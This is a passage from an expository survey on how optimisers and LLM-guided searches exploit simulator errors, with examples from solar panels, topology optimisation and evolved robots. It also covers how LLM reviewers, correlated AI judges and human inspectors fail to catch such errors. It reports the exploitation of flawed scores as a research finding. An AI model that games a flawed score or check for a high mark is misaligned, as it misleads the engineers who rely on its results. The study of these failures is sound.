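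The formula also treats the candidates as independent draws, but an LLM or an optimiser usually builds new candidates from earlier high scorers. If a feature scored well because of a simulator error, more candidates in the next round will have it.

### When the errors are rare and large

A software bug can leave nearly all designs' scores unchanged and add an enormous amount to a few, whereas normally distributed errors are rarely many times their usual size.

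Suppose one design in 500 in the example above triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score, whatever its true value. With ten candidates, there is a 2% chance that at least one triggers it. With 100 candidates the chance is 18%, and with 1,000 it is 86%. Such a design nearly always wins, but is usually not much better than the average design. The winner's true value now averages 13 points with ten candidates, 18 with 100 and only 8 with 1,000, so the engineer would have done better to stop at 100. Yet the bug raises the average score by just 0.2 points. Anyone who tested the simulator on a few dozen random designs would probably conclude that it was accurate.

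*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general result along these lines. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise it. The paper is about training language models, but the theorem applies to any score. It assumes that the error X and the true value V are independent, and that very large errors are far more common than very large true values. As the required score t rises,

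E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

In words, designs picked for an extremely high score are on average no better than designs picked at random.

The shape of the error distribution therefore matters more than overall accuracy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that with normal errors, the link between score and goal weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. When large errors are common enough, the two can become negatively correlated. In one such case, with an overall correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. The correlation in the normal example above is also about 0.9, but picking one design out of 1,000 was worthwhile there.

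These results don't show that any particular simulator has such errors. But researchers have repeatedly seen simulator exploitation, in which a design gets a high score because of a flaw or gap in the simulator.

### Floating solar panels

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, released by Google Research and Harvard University in May 2026, gives the fullest recent account. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) set out to improve on the flat solar panel. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, the sun is only about 20 degrees above the horizon, and a flat panel catches about a third of the light it would get face-on. Structures with panels at several angles do better. In 2012 another research group published a simulator for such structures and a design called the open cube, whose floor and four walls are all solar panels.

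The team gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, which located the original code and reproduced the main results. It also found several small mistakes in the optics, which the team corrected.

The simulator represents a structure as a list of triangles. Every six minutes between sunrise and sunset on 21 June, it calculates the sun's position and traces a line from each small piece of panel towards the sun to check whether another panel blocks it. It then calculates how much light enters the panel at that angle, follows the reflected light for one bounce and adds up the energy over the day. It counts only direct sunlight.

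A system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) searched for structures with a higher daily yield by modifying the programs that generate them. An LLM reads a program and how its structure performed, then writes a modified version, and the successive versions form a tree.

The first search produced structures that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. Some of these structures had panels hanging in mid-air, where light could pass underneath. The simulator modelled only optics, so panels needed no support. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity test. The test starts with the triangles that touch the ground, then repeatedly adds any triangle that shares a corner with one already reached. If any triangle is left over, the structure gets a heavy penalty. The test doesn't measure strength, so a large panel attached by one corner would still pass.

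After that patch, the search again found high-scoring designs, this time with slivers of panel less than a millimetre across and panels stacked on top of each other. When checking for blocked light, the ray tracer missed surfaces separated by such tiny gaps because its numerical precision was limited. Simulated light passed through solid panels, so several panels could collect the same light. Other structures extended outside the permitted space to avoid being shaded. The team added penalties for overlaps and enforced the boundaries.

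Patching thus became a loop. ERA searched, the simulator scored the results, and Antigravity and a human expert looked for anything physically impossible. Antigravity then patched the simulator or the scoring rule, and the search began again. The team reports these yields from the patched simulator:

| Structure | Limit on panel area (flat panel = 1) | Daily energy (mW·h) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 |
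| "High Table" (ERA) | 3 | 2,011.8 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 2,265.3 |
| South-facing cavity (ERA) | 5 | 2,330.5 |
| "Tilted Waffle" (ERA) | 20 | 2,314.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the cavity and the open cube, which have the same panel area. The cavity collects 2.9% more. It collects 2.3 times as much as the flat panel but uses five times the panel area. The floating structures' fourfold score came from the unpatched simulator, so it cannot be compared with any row of the table.

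Brenner and colleagues describe a space 20 metres wide, but by their own formulas, the flat panel's peak output of 122.7 milliwatts corresponds to a panel about 3.5 centimetres wide. The yields therefore don't represent those of a rooftop installation. The ratios still hold as long as all the structures have the same scale.

The 2.9% gain may partly reflect simulator error, because the cavity was the top scorer among 200 candidates. If 200 designs were all as good as the cube, and the simulator's errors varied between them with a standard deviation of 1.1%, the top scorer would look about 3% better than the cube on average. The real candidates differed far more in quality, so this example overstates the effect, but the study gives no error estimate for the ray tracer, so the size of the effect is unknown. The study also covers only one day in one city and includes no physical test.

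A search can also stop before it finds the best design, as the Tilted Waffle shows. The limit of 20 allowed four times as much panel as the cavity has, yet the result was slightly worse. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to panels shading each other. But designs did not have to use all the panel allowed. The cavity itself would have met the looser limit, so the search evidently missed at least one better design.

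### Checkerboards

Structural engineers had encountered simulator exploitation decades earlier in topology optimisation, a method for working out where to put a limited amount of material so that a part is as stiff as possible. The software gives each finite element in the available space a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid).

The resulting designs often had regions where solid and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. As Sigmund and Petersson (1998) recount in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, people at first believed that these regions were some kind of optimal fine structure. In the mid-1990s, two research groups showed that the finite-element simulation was overestimating their stiffness.

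The simplest square elements have connection points only at their four corners and can deform in only a few ways. When two solid squares touch at a corner, they share a connection point, and the simulation passes force through it as if the material were continuous. A checkerboard region therefore seems stiffer than the same amount of material spread out evenly. In a real part, squares joined only at corners would carry almost no load.

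The standard remedy is a filter. At each step, the optimiser calculates how much the part's stiffness would change if an element had slightly more material. The filter replaces this number with a weighted average over the element and its neighbours, with weights that fall linearly to zero at a chosen radius. With a radius of 1.5 element widths, the element itself has a weight of 1.5, the four beside it 0.5 each and the four diagonal ones about 0.09 each. The full formula also takes the elements' densities into account. In a checkerboard, the four elements beside a solid one are empty and vice versa, so the averaging evens out the differences and the pattern disappears.

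The filter keeps the optimiser from producing checkerboards but does not make the simulation more accurate, so the simulation would still overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard drawn by hand. Sigmund and Petersson call the method purely heuristic, although it worked well in practice. Elements with eight or nine connection points give checkerboards a more realistic stiffness, but they need much more computing and don't prevent the pattern in every formulation.

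Sigmund and Petersson also warn against smoothing the finished picture with image processing, which many commercial programs did automatically. Smoothing hides the one visible sign that would have made a reviewer suspicious, but leaves the underlying error in place.

Filters are still used. *STORX* (2026), which presents open-source topology optimisation software, applies a density filter to prevent checkerboards, which it describes as an artefact of finite elements that overestimate stiffness.

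Faster methods have since introduced a new version of the problem. Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar (2018), in *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization*, use methods that describe the design in finer detail than the simulation does. These can be about 3 times faster than the traditional approach in two dimensions and 30 times faster in three. But the designs can contain "QR-patterns", which *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (2020) describes as checkerboards smaller in scale than a single element. Filters can suppress these patterns too, but some detail is lost. Gupta and colleagues instead refine the simulation where the patterns appear.

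### Robots that run on simulator errors

The most vivid examples are robot designs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs in software by repeatedly copying the best ones with random changes.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures. His simulator advanced in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when parts moved quickly. Some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that these errors added energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In later work on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computing time by taking longer steps for robots with fewer cells. The search found tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed these cells back out, and the repeated pushes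 made the robots vibrate across the ground.

In 1997 Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

A useless design can also score highly because the specification is wrong. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average ground speed, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. The simulated physics was correct, but the score did not measure what he wanted, so a better simulator would not have helped.

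Some strange designs are sound. One research team asked for a six-legged robot that could walk without its feet touching the ground, and expected the search to find nothing. The search produced a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. A reviewer who rejected everything that looked impossible would have rejected this robot, just as some drone pilots rejected the odd-looking drone with the better figures.

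Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often exploitation happens. Several of the simulators were also much cruder than today's engineering software. But the conditions that produced the errors remain common, because simulators still use approximations to save time and searches still test designs that the programmers never imagined.

LLMs now propose robot bodies in similar searches. In *When Search Becomes Memory*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 design soft robots on grids of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 cells. Before simulating a body, their software checks that its parts are all connected and include at least one actuator, much as the solar team did after finding the floating panels. The system records which structures worked and uses these notes in later searches. On average, it matched or beat an ordinary evolutionary search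 on every task. However, if a structure scored well because of a simulator error, the notes would carry that error into the next search. Wang and colleagues do not report such a case, but they warn against treating lessons from simulation as ready for hardware.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-written programs for physical machines, cites a walking robot whose training reward came from a search in simulation alone. The real robot's speed was 0.0 metres per second. This may have been an ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality rather than exploitation of simulator errors in the strict sense. In *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), researchers built three LLM-proposed designs for continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like a tentacle. All three had performed well in simulation, and all three worked when built. The LLM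 had to stay within a restricted set of possible designs, which probably left less room for exploitation. Three hand-picked successes are little evidence of how a typical top-scoring design would perform.

Physical tests can also reward the wrong thing. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip rather than in a simulator, until it could distinguish two signals perfectly. The circuit depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that chip. An engineer who tunes a design on one prototype can run into the same problem, and would need to test the design on other copies and in other conditions.

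### What patching can remove

Patching a simulator removes only the errors that somebody has recognised, so a new search can exploit others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that used a well-tested energy model. The best result had all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists involved changed the model to rule this out and ran the search again, but the new best results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

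Patching went better for Sims, whose creatures eventually found ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics. A patch is also more useful when it rules out a whole class of designs. The connectivity test excludes every floating panel, not just those in the structure that prompted it, and a filter against checkerboards works for both brackets and bridges. But a broad rule can exclude too much. Requiring a walking robot to use its feet, for example, would have excluded the elbow-walker.

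The exploits in all of these cases were noticeable because the panels floated, the atoms coincided, or the brakes were nearly perfect so soon that Feldt grew suspicious. Smaller errors leave no such clue. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example fixes the bug that adds 100 points, but another bug adds 10 points to one design in 20. With 1,000 candidates, a design that benefits from this second bug gets the top score about four times in ten. The top score averages about 38 points, compared with 36 without the bug, so it wouldn't look strange to the engineer.

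## Whether AI reviewers catch what the simulator misses

Engineers have no reason to investigate a wrong score that looks ordinary, so many pipelines have an LLM examine the results before a person sees them. In the solar panel study, for example, the coding agent Antigravity pointed out that some panels were hanging in mid-air. In other pipelines, an LLM interprets the simulator's output or reviews the work of the LLM that proposed the design.

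The simulation model of the welded bracket leaves out the weld, and a reviewer who notices this still has to work out whether it changes the decision. If the yield strength near the joint is only about 138 MPa, the stress of 208 MPa under a 500 N load is too high, but under a 200 N load the stress would be 83 MPa and the bracket would still pass. If the missing weld does change the decision, the reviewer then has to act, for example by making the bar 15 mm deep and running the simulation again.

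### The same flaw, harmless or decisive

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can tell when a simulator's flaw matters. Their simulator predicts how quickly a group of servers running an LLM will answer users. Engineers can use it to choose between, for example, rules for assigning requests to servers.

The researchers copied the simulator and changed one calculation to introduce a flaw. They looked for two workloads, or patterns of incoming requests, on which the altered simulator ranked the same design first. The original simulator agreed on one workload, so the flaw was harmless there, but it ranked a different design first on the other, where the flaw was decisive. Using seven different flaws, they built 29 such pairs, or 58 problems, each with four designs to choose from.

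One flaw affected requests that begin with the same text. A server that has already processed this text can reuse the work, so one design sends each request to the server that can reuse the most, while another sends it to the least busy server. The altered simulator counted reused text only in blocks of 256 tokens (the small pieces of text that LLMs process) instead of 16, which made reuse look less useful than it was. The table shows the time within which 95% of requests finished.

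| Workload | Design | Altered simulator | Original simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw harmless | Least busy server | 1.050 s | 0.703 s |
| Flaw harmless | Most reuse | 1.597 s | 1.233 s |
| Flaw decisive | Least busy server | 0.326 s | 0.230 s |
| Flaw decisive | Most reuse | 0.552 s | 0.180 s |

All four predictions were wrong, but only on the second workload did the error change which design was best.

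Thirteen LLMs from OpenAI, Google and xAI tried each problem three times. They could read the altered simulator's code, settings and predictions, along with a description of how the system should work. Nobody told them what the researchers had changed. If U is the percentage of harmless problems that an LLM got right and O is the percentage of decisive ones, then

Judgment = (U + O) / 2

Disposition = (U − O) / 2

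An LLM that always accepts the simulator's top design gets every harmless problem right and every decisive one wrong, so its judgment is 50 and its disposition is +50. A negative disposition means the LLM does better on the decisive problems than on the harmless ones. The table shows five of the thirteen LLMs. Each count is out of 87, since there are 29 pairs and three attempts at each.

| LLM | Harmless solved | Decisive solved | Both in a pair solved | Judgment | Disposition |
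|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80 | 86 | 79 | 95 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69 | 81 | 65 | 86 | −7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 49 | 37 | 67 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 32 | 32 | 66 | +29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 2 | 2 | 51 | +49 |

GPT-6 Astra, the model that redesigned the stent, was nearly always right. Grok 4.7, which came third on pairs, solved fewer than half of them, as did every model ranked below it. When the models had the original simulator instead, twelve of the thirteen scored at least 97 for judgment. A test with an accurate simulator would therefore have shown almost no difference between them.

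### Finding the flaw and still choosing wrongly

Of the 2,262 answers based on the altered simulator, 1,238 identified the flaw, but 319 of these (about a quarter) still chose the wrong design. In 190 of those 319 answers, the LLM kept the simulator's top design although the flaw was decisive. In 102, it dropped that design although the flaw was harmless. In the other 27, it rightly dropped the design but picked another wrong one.

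GPT-5.6 Terra found the 256-token flaw in two separate attempts at the harmless problem in the table. In one, it weighed the lost reuse against the advantage of a less busy server and kept the right design. In the other, it mentioned only the lost reuse and switched. In another problem, the simulator had ignored congestion on a network connection. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated that this would raise the top design's time from 2.83 to 3.03 seconds, still well below the runner-up's 3.47, and kept the design. Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned the same design because of "severe contention" without estimating the delay. These examples are hand-picked, but a small additional experiment supports them. When the researchers asked LLMs to compare the flaw's effect on each design before deciding, the number of pairs solved rose from 31 to 37 out of 60 in one batch and from 30 to 37 in another.

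All of these counts use the LLMs' final answers. After making its first choice, each LLM had to review it and name any limitation of the simulator that it thought important. During this review, the LLMs corrected 179 wrong choices and changed 50 correct ones to wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and made 10 wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong.

Many corrections probably came from reading the simulator's code for the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol had opened the altered code in 4% of its first attempts, but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. The request to name a limitation also encouraged doubt, and in 46 of the 50 choices spoiled by the review, an LLM gave up a sound recommendation. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol at the outset to check the code against the system description had similarly mixed results. It identified the flaw in 166 answers instead of 112 and solved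 59 decisive problems instead of 34, but it solved 60 harmless problems instead of 76. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a fresh attempt using the same amount of computing, so some of the corrections may have come simply from the extra computing.

In some ways their test was easier than reviewing an engineering simulation. Each altered simulator had one planted flaw in code the LLM could read, and the researchers discarded problems whose files did not support a clear answer. An LLM reviewing a commercial structural simulation usually cannot see the solver's code, which would not reveal a missing weld anyway. The test's correct answers also came from the original simulator rather than from real servers. The scores may therefore not carry over to physics, but they show that an LLM's ability to describe a flaw is a poor guide to whether it will make the right decision.

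### Corrections and stale results

Taverniers and colleagues provide a little evidence from physics about the last step, acting on a problem. They tested an optional LLM critic for their underground-flow system on 12 faulty input files and 12 matching correct ones. Each faulty file contradicted the request in a way the system's ordinary checks did not cover. The critic spotted all 12 contradictions, but only 7 of its 12 corrections passed the input checks, and one of those also changed an unrelated setting. Because the critic fell short of the standard the team had set in advance, they left it out of their main results.

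Any correction also makes the previous simulation out of date. If an agent thins the 12 mm bracket to 10 mm after the simulation, the file still shows 208 MPa, but the stress is now 300 MPa and the bracket would bend.

Zhu, Tong and Ren measured how often agents rerun the simulator after changing a design in *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents* (2026). They used DWSIM, a chemical process simulator, to model gas flowing through a valve, a heater and separators. Each case began with the outlet pressure too low, and the agent had to correct it by adjusting the valve. In August 2026, five of Alibaba's Qwen models attempted eight cases three times each, with and without an instruction to run a new simulation after each change. In both conditions, the agent could see that the design had changed since the last run.

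| | With the instruction (of 120) | Without it (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the simulator before changing anything else | 94 | 32 |
| Made a second change first | 26 | 87 |
| Repaired the design and confirmed it by simulation | 95 | 35 |

The models varied widely around the average. The biggest model reran the simulator first in 21 of 24 attempts with the instruction and in none without it. Another did so in only 1 of 24 attempts with the instruction.

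Zhu and colleagues say that they measured whether agents follow an instruction, not whether they recognise unprompted that a result is out of date. They tested one kind of fault and only Qwen models, with reasoning mode switched off. The old result was always a failure, so no agent could mistake it for approval. They did not test the more dangerous case, in which a design passes and then changes. Software can remove this risk without an LLM by refusing to release a design that differs from the one last simulated.

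### What the Judge Agent checks

A reviewer can also work through a fixed list of tests. Before a simulation runs, Yang's Judge Agent tests for stability and convergence. It also checks whether the units are consistent, whether the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, whether the planning LLM classified the problem correctly and whether the computer has the resources for the run. If a test fails, the pipeline redesigns the simulation up to three times or rejects the problem. After the run, the Judge checks properties such as conservation of mass and physical limits on the results.

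Yang reports that the checks before the run left silent errors in 6% of all cases, and that the checks afterwards caught all but two of these. One of the two involved buckling. A perfectly straight post under too much load can bend either way, depending on tiny disturbances, so an error bound calculated for one solution does not show that the real post may follow the other. Yang proposes rerunning such problems with slightly different inputs to see whether the answer changes abruptly, but has not tested this.

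To test how often the Judge catches wrong specifications, Yang submitted 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, and the planning LLM wrote wrong equations for four of them. Yang says in one place that the Judge caught all four, but elsewhere gives a catch rate of 75%, which would leave 5% of such requests wrong. The two figures differ by only one error, and four cases are too few to make either a reliable estimate. The Judge caught these errors because the units did not match or the values were physically impossible. It would probably miss a load of 500 N entered instead of 500 lb, because newtons are also a unit of force and the value is plausible.

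### Trusted assurances and checked alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, examined how LLMs treat the output of an analysis tool. They asked LLMs to look for security holes in short pieces of C and C++ code and gave them notes from an analysis program. They had falsified some of the notes to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). An LLM could have disproved either by reading the code.

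The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False assurances lowered detection rates by a statistically significant 11 to 19 percentage points in five of the eleven model configurations. False alarms did not significantly lower any configuration's accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

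The LLMs often accepted false assurances without checking them. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it was usually able to detect both.

Telling the LLM to treat assurances as unproven claims raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but on new code the gain shrank to 7 points and could have been chance. A separate call that checked every claim before the audit worked better, raising deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% on code the researchers had not used before. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also have been chance.

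A simulator's "pass" is also an assurance, although nobody has repeated this experiment with physics simulations. The server simulator provides a partial comparison. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the altered simulator's code and settings, it chose that simulator's top design in 31 of 87 decisive problems. When it was also given the simulator's predictions, it chose the top design in 59. GPT-6.1 Sol chose it in only 3, with or without the predictions, so this kind of deference varies greatly between models.

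LLM reviewers can also be too strict. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of LLMs that review chip designs written as code, reports that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 designs, 50 of them flawed, and rejects 45 of the flawed designs and 20% of the 950 sound ones. Of its 235 rejections, 190 are mistaken, or about four in five. An engineer who notices this will probably start to ignore the rejections. In *RTLReviewBench*, asking the LLM to give its reasoning before its verdict helped more than any other change.

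### When two reviewers make the same mistake

Adding a second LLM reviewer seems an easy way to catch more errors. If one reviewer accepts 10% of flawed designs and another accepts 5%, one might expect both to accept only 0.5%. That is correct only if their mistakes are unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

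P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of flawed designs that each reviewer accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For 1,000 flawed designs and error rates of 10% and 5%, it gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Flawed designs that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 21 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

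The better reviewer alone would accept 50 flawed designs. At a correlation of 0.25, adding the other reviewer catches 29 of these, but 21 still get through, about four times as many as simple multiplication would give.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 LLMs judge whether statements were true, and found that the errors in two models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.25. They also used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. By this measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

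One reason is that each reviewer's own accuracy matters as much as the correlation. Suppose an engineer replaces the reviewer in the example that accepts 5% of flawed designs with a less similar one that accepts 10%, and the correlation falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The new pair would be more independent, but about 24 flawed designs would get past both reviewers instead of 21.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine LLM judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are more accurate. Better reviewers will make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger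 share of those mistakes in common.

The same reasoning applies to an AI reviewer and the AI system that proposed the design. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses the proposer's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. If a reviewer misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the proposer's, a test with planted errors understates its miss rate on the proposer's errors by a factor of three. Ghanem also points out that using models from different companies does not guarantee independence, because companies train on much of the same public text and code.

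Ghanem also describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents wrote 48 programs to one specification. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs, mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, a smaller reduction than if the programs had failed independently. In the factory simulations, the agents that read "demand has doubled" made the same mistake in all nine attempts, and a tenth run used as a check would probably have made it too.

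In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of the 145 errors that could be compared, against 82 for the mixed pair. The gain may therefore have come mostly from adding a stronger reviewer, not a different one. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

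A reviewer may also lose independence by reading the proposer's reasoning, as when Claude kept defending its impossible graphene result in the conversation that had produced it. Song's data give this idea little support. On a measure that combines errors found with false reports, the same model scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, not a significant difference. The two set-ups also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request, and Song could not verify all the records.

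A written argument doesn't show a reviewer what its author left out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when researchers put errors into chains of reasoning, both people and LLMs found omissions the hardest to detect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself. For a bracket on a vibrating machine, the proposer's report may contain a correct stress calculation but leave out fatigue. An LLM that receives only this report has to think of vibration by itself, whereas one that also receives the customer's description of the machine can check the calculation against it.

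## How human review and simulator checks fail together

The engineer who signs off a design usually sees only candidates that have already passed the simulator. Two checks should let fewer flawed designs through than one, but how many fewer depends on whether the engineer can spot the flaws the simulator missed, and whether the engineer still looks for them after learning that the design passed.

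### Ten flawed designs or sixteen

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 flawed designs and the simulator check stops 80. A reviewer who catches half of the remaining 20 lets 10 through. If knowing that the designs passed the simulator makes the same reviewer less careful, and the catch rate falls to 20%, 16 get through. Someone who tested the two checks separately would measure catch rates of 80% and 50% and expect 10 flawed designs to get through.

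Sixteen flawed designs can also get through when the reviewer is as careful as ever. Suppose the 50% comes from a test in which the reviewer examined all 100 flawed designs without a simulator. The reviewer may have found 46 of the 80 that the simulator also stops, such as overloaded parts, but only 4 of the 20 that it misses, such as the bracket with the misread load. The formula that Gorbett's group applied to pairs of AI reviewers then gives a correlation of 0.3 between the simulator's errors and the reviewer's. Hiding the simulator's pass mark might make a careless reviewer more careful, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who is already careful and has never seen the customer's request.

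To decide how far to trust a design that has passed, an engineer needs the probability that it is flawed:

P(flawed | passed) = f m / (f m + (1 − f) s)

Here f is the share of all candidates that are flawed, m is the share of flawed designs that pass and s is the share of sound designs that pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are flawed, and the simulator check passes 20% of the flawed ones and 95% of the sound ones. Then

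P = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 = 2.3%

The table adds a reviewer who approves every sound design.

| Checks | Flawed designs released | Sound designs released | Share of released designs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Simulator, then a reviewer who catches 50% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Simulator, then a reviewer who catches 20% | 16 | 855 | 1.8% |

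The result depends heavily on how often the AI system's designs are flawed. If half were flawed, the same simulator check would pass 100 flawed designs and 475 sound ones, so 17% of the passed designs would be flawed.

In the first example, a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2.3%, so an engineer can reasonably worry less. But the reviewer then sees only about one flawed design in 44, and people tend to miss rare things. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes this low-prevalence effect in searches for tumours on mammograms and weapons in luggage. A good simulator check could therefore lower the reviewer's catch rate even if the reviewer never saw its result.

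### After a wrong all-clear

The fall from 50% to 20% is invented. The most useful evidence comes from medicine and factory inspection, because no experiment on engineering design comes as close to measuring such a fall. In the drone study by Xu and colleagues, the simulator's score defined the right answer, so nobody could have caught a simulator error. The gear-train interfaces that Ataei and colleagues tested had no pass label.

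Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decide which patients needed a follow-up scan. In three of the sessions, each image came with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal". The radiologists believed AI programs had produced the labels, but the researchers had chosen them and labeled four X-rays showing lung cancer "Normal". Without labels, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. With the false "Normal" label, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the labels.

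This pilot was small, and its analysis covers five radiologists, so each percentage is based on 20 decisions. The session without labels always came first. Correct labels also made the radiologists more accurate. But an earlier mammography study that Bernstein and colleagues cite also found that readers did worse when the aid was wrong. When a computer aid failed to mark a cancer, 21% of the readers using it said that cancer was present, compared with 46% of readers without it.

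The radiologists also went along with a false "Abnormal" label more often when they thought it would stay in the patient's file (86.0% of the time) than when they thought it would be deleted (80.5%). For a false "Normal", the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to disagree with an AI system when a record will show that they did. Logging every result in a design pipeline helps auditors, but it also creates such a record.

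Factory inspection is closer to engineering. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were complete for the first 240 images but left out five defects after that. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3.

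The two groups spent the same time on each board and uncovered the same share of it, about 90%. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If that is right, a manager could not detect the problem from records of how long an engineer spent on each design. However, the result is not strong, because by the published test statistic, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

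The next table applies these catch rates to the 20 flawed designs that the simulator passed in the first example. The figures give a sense of scale and do not predict how engineers would behave.

| Task | Catch rate alone | Catch rate after a wrong all-clear | Missed of 20, alone | Missed of 20, after the all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 46% | 21% | 11 | 16 |
| Circuit boards | 85% | 66% | 3 | 7 |
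| Chest X-rays | 97% | 67–79% | 1 | 4–7 |

The mammography figures almost match the invented ones. In the other two tasks, reviewers still caught most errors after a wrong all-clear, but they missed at least twice as many as before.

Two checks can still be much better than one. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and students working with it found an average of 3.3 of the remaining five, leaving fewer than two. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects and missed about 19.

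Cymek's 2024 experiments with pairs of people support the same conclusion. Two inspectors are rarely independent, because each knows that somebody else is checking too. The second inspector could see the first one's marks in only one of the two experiments. Those who saw the marks spent less time searching, but they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone. In an earlier study of document checking that Cymek reviews, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first had been highly reliable, but not if the first had been less reliable. Engineers' attention may therefore drop more when they know the simulator is good.

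Some evidence suggests that reviewers are more cautious about AI output. In the survey of code reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% said they trust the author's reasoning when a person wrote the code, but only 15.0% said they trust AI-written code if its tests pass. About half said they examine AI-written code more strictly. These self-reports may not match what reviewers do, since the students in the circuit-board experiment also believed they were searching hard. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured behaviour in an online fact-checking task and found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet also gave the prediction too little weight.

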